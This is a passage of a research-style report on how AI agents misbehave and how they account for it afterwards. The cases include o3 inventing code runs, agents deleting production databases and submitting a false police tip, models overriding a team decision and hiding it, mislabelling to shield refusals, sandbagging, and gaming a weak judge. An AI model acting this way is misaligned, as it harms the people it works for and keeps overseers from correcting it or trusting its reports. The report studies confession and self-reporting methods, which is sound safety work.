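| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios. In the first, though, they do no better than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, so the figures are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 is an outlier than that models are steadily improving. The assessment also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in its results.

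In every harmful run of the first scenario, Mythos 5 had described at least part of the situation as fake. It was right, because the auditor was simulating everything. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A model that concludes this from clumsy simulated messages may not be biased, so the rates can't be used to predict behaviour on the real internet.

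Anthropic searched for a cause in training and only partly succeeded. It looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Milder biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for the five models examined, most commonly as an argument that a violation didn't matter because the tests wouldn't check for it. The rates didn't rise during training, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding the habit. Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts as harmless in a simulation in only about 0.025% of its episodes, but it did so more often than most other recent models.

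Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably made things worse. It trained two. The first included early versions of exercises meant to teach a model its limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded only accepting failure. The second left these out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic said at the release that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in its tests, though it sometimes took reckless actions and its internal activity indicated awareness that they were transgressive.

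Anthropic now considers removing those exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of the exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The comparison supports training models to accept failure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing unnecessary questions. That penalty could also teach a model to skip necessary questions, such as whether a target is real or who gave permission to attack it.

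## What o3 and the PocketOS agent said when questioned

Anthropic could replay Mythos 5's record many times with the evidence changed, but most people who find that an agent has done something wrong can only ask it what happened and why. In 2025, an OpenAI model answered such questions by defending work it had never done. In 2026, a coding agent that had deleted a company's database answered with a long list of its own faults.

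### A prime number divisible by three

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in April 2025. The lab tested a version of o3 that had no tools and so couldn't run code, but the model often said it had run code.

In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. The model gave a long number and, when the user questioned it, claimed overwhelming statistical evidence that the number was prime. When pressed further, it said it had checked the number with a Python program, and it wrote out the program's supposed output, including performance figures. The number was divisible by 3, which anyone can check by adding up the digits. A real primality test would have caught this almost at once. When the user pointed out the error, the model still didn't admit that there had been no program. It said it had generated a genuine prime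 but miscopied it because of a clipboard glitch, and that it had since closed the program that held the original.

The model admitted only what the user could disprove, which was that the number was wrong. It still claimed to have run code, which the user had no way to check. It therefore answered each objection by inventing more detail, when it could have truthfully said "I can't run code" at any point.

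Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations, some written by people and others by AI agents built to draw out odd behaviour, and searched them with its own analysis software. It counted 352 times that o3 invented detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. In 71 transcripts, the model claimed to have used a laptop of its own outside ChatGPT. These counts don't show how often o3 does this in ordinary use, because many of the conversations were attempts to provoke such claims. Transluce also found that the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini falsely claimed to run code, and that OpenAI's reasoning models did so more often than its GPT models.

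Some of the causes Transluce proposed apply to any language model, such as a tendency to invent facts and training that rewards agreeable answers. Others concern reasoning models. If training rewards only correct final answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets more reward on average than admitting that the task is impossible. A model that had a code tool during training may also write as though it still has one.

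OpenAI's system removed o3's chain of thought from the conversation after each turn, which Transluce suggests may help explain the model's false account. When the user asked how o3 had found the number, the conversation contained the number but not the reasoning that produced it. The accurate answer was that o3 no longer had that information, but it may have described the method a programmer would normally use instead. The missing reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because o3 didn't need it to know that it has no laptop. Transluce had no access to the training process and offered all of these causes as hypotheses.

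The released o3 was a different product that could use Python and browse the web while it reasoned, according to OpenAI's April 2025 system card. Its claims to have run code could therefore be true, which made false ones harder to spot. Users kept finding fabrications. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who complained that the model tried to slip made-up information into his email drafts.

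OpenAI (2025) described the next major model, GPT-5, as substantially better on hallucination and sycophancy. At its launch that August, the company reported that, in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for o3. Its definition of deception included lying about which tools a model had run. The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI was measuring its own models, and neither figure separately measures what a model says after a user objects.

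### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. Nearly everything known about the agent's conduct comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted the next day.

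According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. This required a token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could also delete data. The agent sent a single request, Railway's system required no confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

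The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

He also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent began its reply with a rule against guessing, written in capitals with an expletive. It then said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments used the same volume or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted another rule, against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them, and said it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

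Railway confirmed the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that Railway's system had carried out the request as it would any other with a valid token. He disputed Crane's complaint that every Railway token carried full powers, listing narrower kinds and saying that this one had the widest access available. But he conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to end up with too much access.

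Cursor and Anthropic don't appear to have given their own accounts. ABC News asked both for comment, according to its article *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane told ABC that the incident hadn't changed his overall view of AI.

### How much of the data came back

The reports conflict mainly because they describe different days. In his first post, Crane said he had restored a three-month-old backup and that large gaps remained. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* still described a partial backup on 28 April, but by then Crane had announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes that message, dated 27 April, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab wrote that the customer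 was back "with all their data", and Railway confirmed the recovery in an email to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

So PocketOS got its data back within about three days. The evidence that nothing was missing is mostly Railway's own statement, but Crane mentions no gaps in the message.

The companies also gave different accounts of the backups. Crane said Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. Abdelwahab said Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the request had made the customer's backups look unavailable. But he also said Railway would now delay deleting backups too, which suggests the request had at least begun to delete them.

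The recovery would have been hard to predict. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that deletion through this route was immediate and permanent. Railway said the same in its documentation. It allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but only for deletions made through its website. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour period now also covered requests from programs.

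### Checking the confession against the record

Crane could verify only part of the agent's reply. Railway's records confirm the deletion, and Crane knew he hadn't asked for it. But the agent also said it had guessed, which is a claim about how it reached its decision, and the reply is the only published evidence for that claim.

At least three explanations fit. The agent may have assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, as it said. It may never have considered what else the volume served. Or it may have recognised the danger and gone ahead, as Mythos 5 did in many of its reruns. All three lead to the same request. The agent's reasoning before the request might show which is right, but Crane's post doesn't include any of it.

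The word "guessed" may also come from the instructions. The reply begins by quoting a rule against guessing, so that explanation of the failure was already in the context when Crane asked his question. If the rule had said "always read the documentation", the agent might have said instead that its main failure was not reading the documentation.

The agent's confession was severe, but it left out the token, a key from an unrelated file that let the agent delete the database. An engineer would want to know about the key first, since it could be used to do more damage. The agent also overstated its violations. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a system for tracking changes to code, but the deletion was a request to a hosting company. Extending the rule to cover the deletion was sensible, but the agent then declared that it had violated every principle it was given, which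 its short list doesn't establish.

Critics read the reply as sycophancy. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that nobody should expect the agent to assign blame accurately, and the writer adds that such a forceful confession would make him suspect he had made the mistake himself. Crane doesn't say how he worded his question, but he asked it after an obvious disaster, and models often agree with accusations. Sycophancy is plausible but hard to establish from one reply, because the deletion was wrong and an agent that was only trying to be accurate would have admitted it too.

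Either remedy in the reply, asking Crane before deleting anything or checking what the volume contained, would have prevented the loss. But the agent could quote its rules afterwards because they were already in its instructions, so another rule in capital letters probably wouldn't have helped much. Crane himself concluded that instructions to a model are advice, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits. A token that can't delete volumes works whether or not the agent follows its instructions, and so does a confirmation prompt that requires a person to approve the request.

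Apologies also do little for the next user. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that another agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

### Whether models can explain what they did

When an agent is asked why it did something, it can draw on its record, on general knowledge of why such things happen, and possibly on some trace of the process that produced the action. Only that trace would give it information that an outside reader of the same record lacks.

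*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) shows how easily general knowledge can stand in for that trace. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model's training text contains many explanations of that method. An agent's explanation of a deleted database could likewise follow the pattern of the many reports that engineers write after failures.

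Reasoning written before an action is better evidence, but it also omits causes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Even a complete log from PocketOS might therefore not have been enough to establish why the agent acted.

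Other experiments suggest that models have some access to the causes of their choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make choices, such as between apartments, according to randomly assigned priorities. A model might learn to give ceiling height a lot of weight and natural light very little. The training examples showed only choices, not the priorities behind them, but the models could afterwards report those priorities with moderate accuracy. Further training on such reports made the models more accurate, including about other kinds of choices.

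Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested something closer to explaining an earlier action in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He put an out-of-place word into a Claude model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. He then repeated the test, but added internal activity associated with the word while the model processed the earlier text. The model accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. So the model was drawing on something about its earlier internal state as well as the text, but a false signal there could produce a sincere-sounding but false explanation. Lindsey found such abilities highly unreliable. In a related test, the best models noticed an artificially added thought only about 20% of the time.

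No agent in these experiments had to explain a destructive action it had just taken in ordinary work. The accuracy of such explanations is therefore unknown, and the PocketOS confession is best treated as a hypothesis.

Researchers could test that hypothesis by adding a line just before the deletion saying that the volume served production, then resampling, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If the agent then stopped, that would support the claim that it had guessed wrong. If it deleted the volume as often as before, something else caused the deletion. They could also give the bare log to a different model and ask it to explain the deletion as though it were the agent. A nearly identical confession would suggest that the agent could have written the original without inside knowledge.

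In November 2025, Anthropic tested ways to stop models from stating things they believed to be false, and found that training on general examples of honesty and using prompts that encourage it worked best. But an agent that doesn't know why it deleted a volume isn't lying when it offers a plausible reason, so these methods address a different problem. Training a model to confess has the same limit because, as *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* notes, models don't confess to behaviour they don't know is wrong.

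### What a useful account contains

Right after an error, the principal mostly needs to know what can still be saved, and an agent that confesses may also be wrong about that. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's production database, despite his instructions to change nothing. It admitted a catastrophic error and told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, its false report could have done him more harm than the deletion did.

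The PocketOS agent made a similar claim when it called deleting a volume about as irreversible as an action can be. Railway's documentation supported this claim, but the agent said it hadn't read the documentation. Railway recovered the data.

A useful account separates what the agent did, what it knows about the result, what it is guessing, and what can still be undone. The right-hand column below is an invented example of what the PocketOS agent could have reported using information it had or could have quickly looked up.

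| Part of the account | What the confession contained | What would have helped Crane |
|---|---|---|
| What was done | It deleted a volume without being asked | The volume's identifier, the time, the exact request, and the file where it found the token |
| What is known | It ran no checks beforehand | The request succeeded and the live service can't reach its database |
| What is guessed | It "guessed" that only staging would be affected, stated as the known cause | It may have assumed this, but the log doesn't show why it chose deletion |
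| What can be undone | Nothing specific; it called such deletions irreversible | The documentation says the deletion is permanent, but Railway may hold other copies and should hear about it immediately |

The agent should send the first and last parts immediately, without waiting to be asked, because the chance of recovery can shrink with time. It should also stop making changes. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse while trying to fix it. Attempting a repair with the same token would have risked further damage.

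The principal can help by asking about the present state before asking for reasons. An agent can answer "What did you change, and what have you confirmed since?" by reading its log and running checks, but "Why did you do this?" encourages it to make up an explanation. Crane could have waited until the data was safe before asking about the cause, and then revoked the token before letting any agent investigate.

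## Training a model to confess its own faults

The PocketOS agent confessed to a disaster that its principal had already discovered. A confession is more useful when it reveals a fault nobody has noticed, and OpenAI has tried to train a model to write such confessions. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues described the method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). In the paper, a confession is a separate report that the model writes on request after its main answer, stating where it broke instructions or may have erred.

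### From the answer to the confession

The model first does its task as usual. The developer then sends a system message asking for a report on the answer. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the report has three parts. The model lists every instruction, constraint and objective the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones. It then assesses whether the answer satisfied each one. Finally, it lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls it faced.

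Suppose the price agent gets this request just after it opens the second price list. Its objectives would include emailing all 400 customers and giving them the approved price. An honest assessment would mark the emailing as done and the price as unconfirmed, and would list the newer file with $540 as an uncertainty. But the manager never said "approved", so the agent has to infer that objective. If it lists only "email customers the price", it can truthfully report full compliance.

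OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning form of GPT-5, to write these reports. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* explains that part of the time, training rewarded the model's answers as usual. The rest of the time, the model wrote a confession, and a second model, the judge, graded it after reading the request, the answer and the confession. The judge scored how complete the list of objectives was, how accurate the assessment was, and whether any uncertainties were missing. It wasn't told whether the model had actually complied. It didn't see the chain of thought either, because Barak and colleagues, who worked on the method, found that this didn't help much and wanted a method that would still work if future models' reasoning became unreadable.

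The confession's reward has no effect on the answer's reward. If one score covered both, a model that had taken a shortcut would lose points by admitting it, and training would teach it not to admit shortcuts. With separate rewards, a model that cheats on a coding test and says so keeps any reward it got for cheating and also scores well for the admission. The separation also stops a model from raising its answer's score by committing a fault and then confessing to it.

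The same weights still produce both texts, so training the confession could in theory change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Developers can then train the reporter to flag faults as readily as they like without affecting the main model.

### Why honesty might be the easiest way to score

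A model could also learn to fool the judge that grades its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, but argue that telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a lie that survives checking. They imagine a programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of passing by a trick, so training favours the trick. Suppose that denying the trick afterwards would also fool the confession judge half the time. The model could more easily point to the trick in its own code. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

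An admission is also easier to check than a denial, because the judge only has to verify the one fault the model pointed out, instead of searching the whole answer for faults as it would to confirm a denial.

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that didn't have that many words, and the judge caught fewer and fewer violations. The same weak judge model also graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

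The published example is a little less candid than that suggests. In OpenAI's paraphrase, the model admits that its first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words, but it presents the bracketed numbers as part of its attempt to comply. It doesn't mention that the numbers could mislead a reader, although its chain of thought had noted that the counts might not be exact.

The argument fails when the judge is more likely to accept a false denial than a true admission. A reader discussing the post by Barak and colleagues described a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. If an accepted report earns one point and a rejected one earns nothing, the model averages 0.999 points by hiding the tampering and 0.95 by disclosing it. The model does best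 by admitting a few minor faults and leaving out the serious one.

The reader suggested a bonus for accurately confessing the worst fault. In this case, a bonus of about 0.05 points would be enough. But if the judge understood the explanation only a fifth of the time, the bonus would have to be about 4 points, and a model might then score higher by exaggerating its faults. The researchers replied that they were exploring ways to strengthen the judge, such as giving it more computing power than the model it grades, and were shaping the reward to penalise omissions heavily. A penalty alone would have to exceed 49 points if the judge detected only one case in a thousand, but no penalty would be needed if it detected one in ten.

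### What the trained model admitted

OpenAI gave the trained model tests designed to provoke faults such as invented facts, disobeyed instructions, tricks to pass a test, and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. This figure doesn't measure how often the model admitted its faults, because the total includes answers with no fault. If a model misbehaved in 10% of its answers, for example, a 4.4% rate would mean it hid or missed almost half of its faults.

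In 11 of the 12 evaluations in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. The evaluations tested whether the model followed instructions, resisted attempts to get around its rules, and gave accurate answers. They also included a coding task that was impossible because the program had to run in essentially no time.

The most detailed results concern hallucination, in which a model states invented information as fact. Across five evaluations, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports the shares in the middle column below. The right-hand column applies the same error rates to a hypothetical case in which only 5% of answers contain a hallucination.

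| Outcome | Share of answers in the tests | Answers per 1,000 if 5% contain a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated and admitted it | 39.2% | 47 |
| Hallucinated and didn't admit it | 2.9% | 3 |
| Didn't hallucinate but admitted doing so | 11% | 196 |
| Didn't hallucinate and didn't claim to | 42.2% | 754 |

The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of answers, and hallucinated without admitting it in another 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. It also made false admissions in 11% of answers, so about 78% of its admissions were true. These rates are approximate because the four shares add up to 95.3%, and the summary doesn't account for the other 4.7%. If those answers were all unadmitted hallucinations, the share of hallucinations admitted would fall to about 84%. If they were all false admissions, the share of admissions that were true would fall to about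 71%.

A confession that misses a hallucination may do more harm than no confession, because a clean report gives the user a reason not to check. In the price case, a manager who reads "complied with all objectives" may not ask finance about the $480. If the model instead confesses to a fault it didn't commit, the manager spends a few minutes checking with finance, or loses good work by throwing it away unchecked.

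False admissions become the larger problem when faults are rare. In the tests, the model falsely confessed to about 21% of its sound answers. At that rate, the company in the right-hand column would get 243 admissions per 1,000 answers, and only about one in five would be true. Its staff might soon stop reading them. False admissions may well be rarer in ordinary work than in tests designed to provoke faults, but a developer would need to measure the rate in ordinary work before showing confessions to users.

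In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the untrained model already rarely accused itself of the fault. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. This helps anyone reading the confessions, but a model that says it is unsure isn't necessarily lying, so the training may have made the model more thorough without making it more honest.

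Confessions got worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. The researchers describe most of these as borderline cases. But the motive is what matters most to a developer, since wrong answers alone could just mean that the questions were hard.

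### Faults the model doesn't recognise

OpenAI found that almost all the missed faults came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate cover-ups, but it means confessions are weakest where a principal most needs outside help. Before the price agent opens the second file, it would report that $480 was the right price even in a perfectly honest confession.

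Routinely asking a model to confess can still uncover errors that it can recognise but hasn't looked for. The models in Tsui's study corrected many of their own mistakes when prompted with the word "Wait", and asking a model to check each objective may work similarly.

The list of uncertainties also helps. Barak and colleagues point out that a model can report a difficult decision even when it can't resolve it. In their example, a safety policy leaves it unclear whether to refuse a request. The model may be unable to work out what to do but still recognize that it should mention the problem. Likewise, once the price agent has seen both files, it can report the conflict without deciding which price is approved.

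Barak and colleagues concede that the report's rigid structure may miss "unknown-unknowns", faults that neither the model nor the report's designer thought to include, and that a chain of thought is better at revealing them. They also tested how well a monitor could detect what had influenced a model's answer, such as a hint or a bias. In many cases, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes improved the results. The test doesn't suit confessions well, because being influenced by a hint isn't always a fault.

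### Confessing in the same conversation

A model confesses right after it answers, in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their own code too kindly in this arrangement. But it also has an advantage. Barak and colleagues note that the confessing model has the same weights as the model that answered and can draw on the internal activity behind the answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. A fresh reviewer has only the text. Barak and colleagues don't know how much this access helps. They said they hoped to test whether a model confesses more accurately about its own work than about another model's, but they don't appear to have published the comparison yet.

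The model doesn't seem lenient with itself in the hallucination results, since it falsely accused itself in about 21% of its sound answers and missed only about 7% of its hallucinations. The models in the code-rating experiments had no training in confession, so the training may have weakened the bias. It may also have made the model more willing to admit faults in general, which would hide the bias in the averages. To find out, a researcher could ask the trained model to report on its answer in the original conversation, then paste the same answer into a new conversation and ask for the same report. If the model reported more real faults in the new conversation, it would still be going easy on itself in the original one.

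### Hidden goals and reports during the task

OpenAI's tests provoked bad behaviour, but didn't put much pressure on the model to lie about it afterwards. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested a case in which the untrained model did lie. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to make occasional mistakes on factual questions and admit them when asked. They then gave it a different task that required it to pursue a hidden objective alongside the user's while avoiding detection, and questioned it about its objectives.

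The untrained model lied, so questioning it detected none of the hidden objectives, an F1 score of 0. For the trained model, the score was 0.98 out of 1. Its answers also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden objective, compared with none for the untrained model. So training a model to admit wrong answers about facts can also make it admit to hiding an objective. One drawback, which *Spilling the Beans* acknowledges, is that the researchers deliberately lowered the model's accuracy on the factual questions by training it on the mistakes as well as the admissions.

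If an agent has already sent an email or deleted a database, an admission after the task can be too late. In *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, a 2026 conference paper, researchers trained GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 agents to report themselves during the task by calling a tool whenever they were behaving deceptively. In every training example, the researchers had instructed the agent to misbehave. The trained agents also reported themselves in new situations where they had adopted a harmful goal without instruction, including blackmail and leaking data.

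This training significantly reduced the rate of successful attacks that went undetected, and it worked better than outside monitors of similar ability. Outside monitors struggle when harmful actions look ordinary, but the agents' self-reports were about equally reliable however suspicious the actions looked. The agents also kept reporting when the researchers searched for prompts that would suppress the reports.

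Self-reporting still requires the agent to notice that it is deceiving someone. The price agent has no reason to doubt the figure it sends, so it would have nothing to report. It is also unclear whether such training would have helped Mythos 5, which showed no explicit awareness in its reasoning that it was being dishonest.

### What models disclosed without a confession step

Many current models report unauthorised actions in their ordinary messages, without a separate request for a confession. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report on simulated workplaces, tested this in a fictional AI research project. The agent had objected that a planned experiment would harm an AI model's interests, but the team had decided to go ahead. Each of 12 models went through the scenario 20 times, and GPT-5.5 classified the results.

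| Model | Runs with an unauthorised intervention that the model disclosed, of 20 | Runs with one that it hid, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 |
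| Kimi K2.6 | 10 | 1 |

The models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed 80 of their 81 interventions. Disclosure didn't make it acceptable to override a decision that belonged to the team, but it did let the team see what had happened and reverse it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro hid an intervention, the team had no reason to suspect that the experiment hadn't run as planned.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but they leave a wide margin of error. By the researchers' method for calculating error bars, 11 hidden interventions in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, and none in 20 with a rate as high as 16%. The researchers also developed the scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low count may only mean that nobody found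 a version that would trigger the behaviour in that model. In 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, though it hid interventions about as often in the other runs.

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro left its intervention out of a summary and admitted it only when the project lead asked specifically whether the run had used the approved materials and whether the summary omitted any changes. Gemini later said that her questions had left it no room to lie by omission. OpenAI's confession request works similarly, because it makes the model address each objective separately, so leaving something out is harder than in a general summary.

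An accurate confession can also serve the model's own aims. In another version of the scenario, after the project lead caught Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model reasoned that it could confess to trigger an investigation that would stop the experiment. The confession would still have given the team useful facts, but it would not have shown that the model had given up its goal.

Models may also report less honestly when they object to how their reports will be used. OpenAI promises that nothing in a confession will count against the model's reward, but developers want confessions partly so that they can train faults away. In a separate experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to discourage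 such refusals in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would be used that way instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%.

The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to defend, and the four models from other companies whose results they report mislabelled only 1.1% to 14.4% of cases under the first prompt. The models were also judging another model's conduct, so the experiment doesn't measure confessions directly. Researchers could adapt it by telling a confession-trained model that its admissions will be used to remove a behaviour it has defended, and checking whether it still admits to that behaviour.

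## The false tip to Philadelphia police and the published rules for agents

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. For ten weeks nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, so nobody asked the model about it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave, including when they work as agents. The incident is a useful test of whether such rules, if followed, would have prevented the tip or brought it to light sooner.

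### The tip and how it came to light

Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, was running in an automated test that had it invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It asked the police to contact it if this was relevant, and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m.

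Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect, so the tip had no description to match. The model also left the name and contact fields blank, so the police couldn't have contacted the sender. Both details fit Anthropic's explanation that Claude seemed to be producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anybody. Anthropic adds that its view may change with further analysis, which is more careful than its July account of the hacking incidents, which it later withdrew. But the explanation covers only why the model wrote the text. The invented sighting would have been harmless if the model hadn't submitted the form, but submitting it meant making a false statement to the police.

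The test's instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. By that list alone, the model arguably complied, since it entered no personal data and a tip doesn't delete or break anything. But the false tip could have sent detectives looking for somebody who didn't exist. Any list of forbidden acts is likely to have gaps like this when a program picks the pages at random, because the person writing the list can't know what the forms on those pages are for.

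The site's spam filter caught the tip before it reached the unit that assesses tips. The police haven't explained why, so it is unclear whether the filter would catch a similar one. They say that a person vets every tip before investigators follow it up.

No published account mentions Haiku 4.5 flagging the submission, during the run or afterwards. Anthropic found the tip through a transcript review, which also suggests that no warning reached anyone. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then extended it to tests that deliberately allowed internet access, looking first for incidents as serious as the hacking and later for milder ones.

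Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and shut down the testing process responsible. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that company representatives met the police on 8 October, which may be why ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* gives that as the date of the notice. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. A report from the model on the night it sent the tip could have prevented most of that delay, but only if somebody at Anthropic had been reading such reports.

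### Forms on government websites

In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was explicitly told to fill in a form on a website and stop before the final submission. It submitted several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, describes the website as a government site that Anthropic didn't identify.

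The rule was clear in this case, but the model misjudged which click would break it. If it submitted the form repeatedly within one run, it should have learned from the first submission that no confirmation page was coming. If the submissions came from separate runs, no run could learn from another's mistake, because each starts with an empty record. Either way, repeating the instruction more forcefully would probably not have helped, because the model seems to have thought it was still following the rule.

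In another case, an unreleased research model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The model then found the real website and submitted the real form. Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

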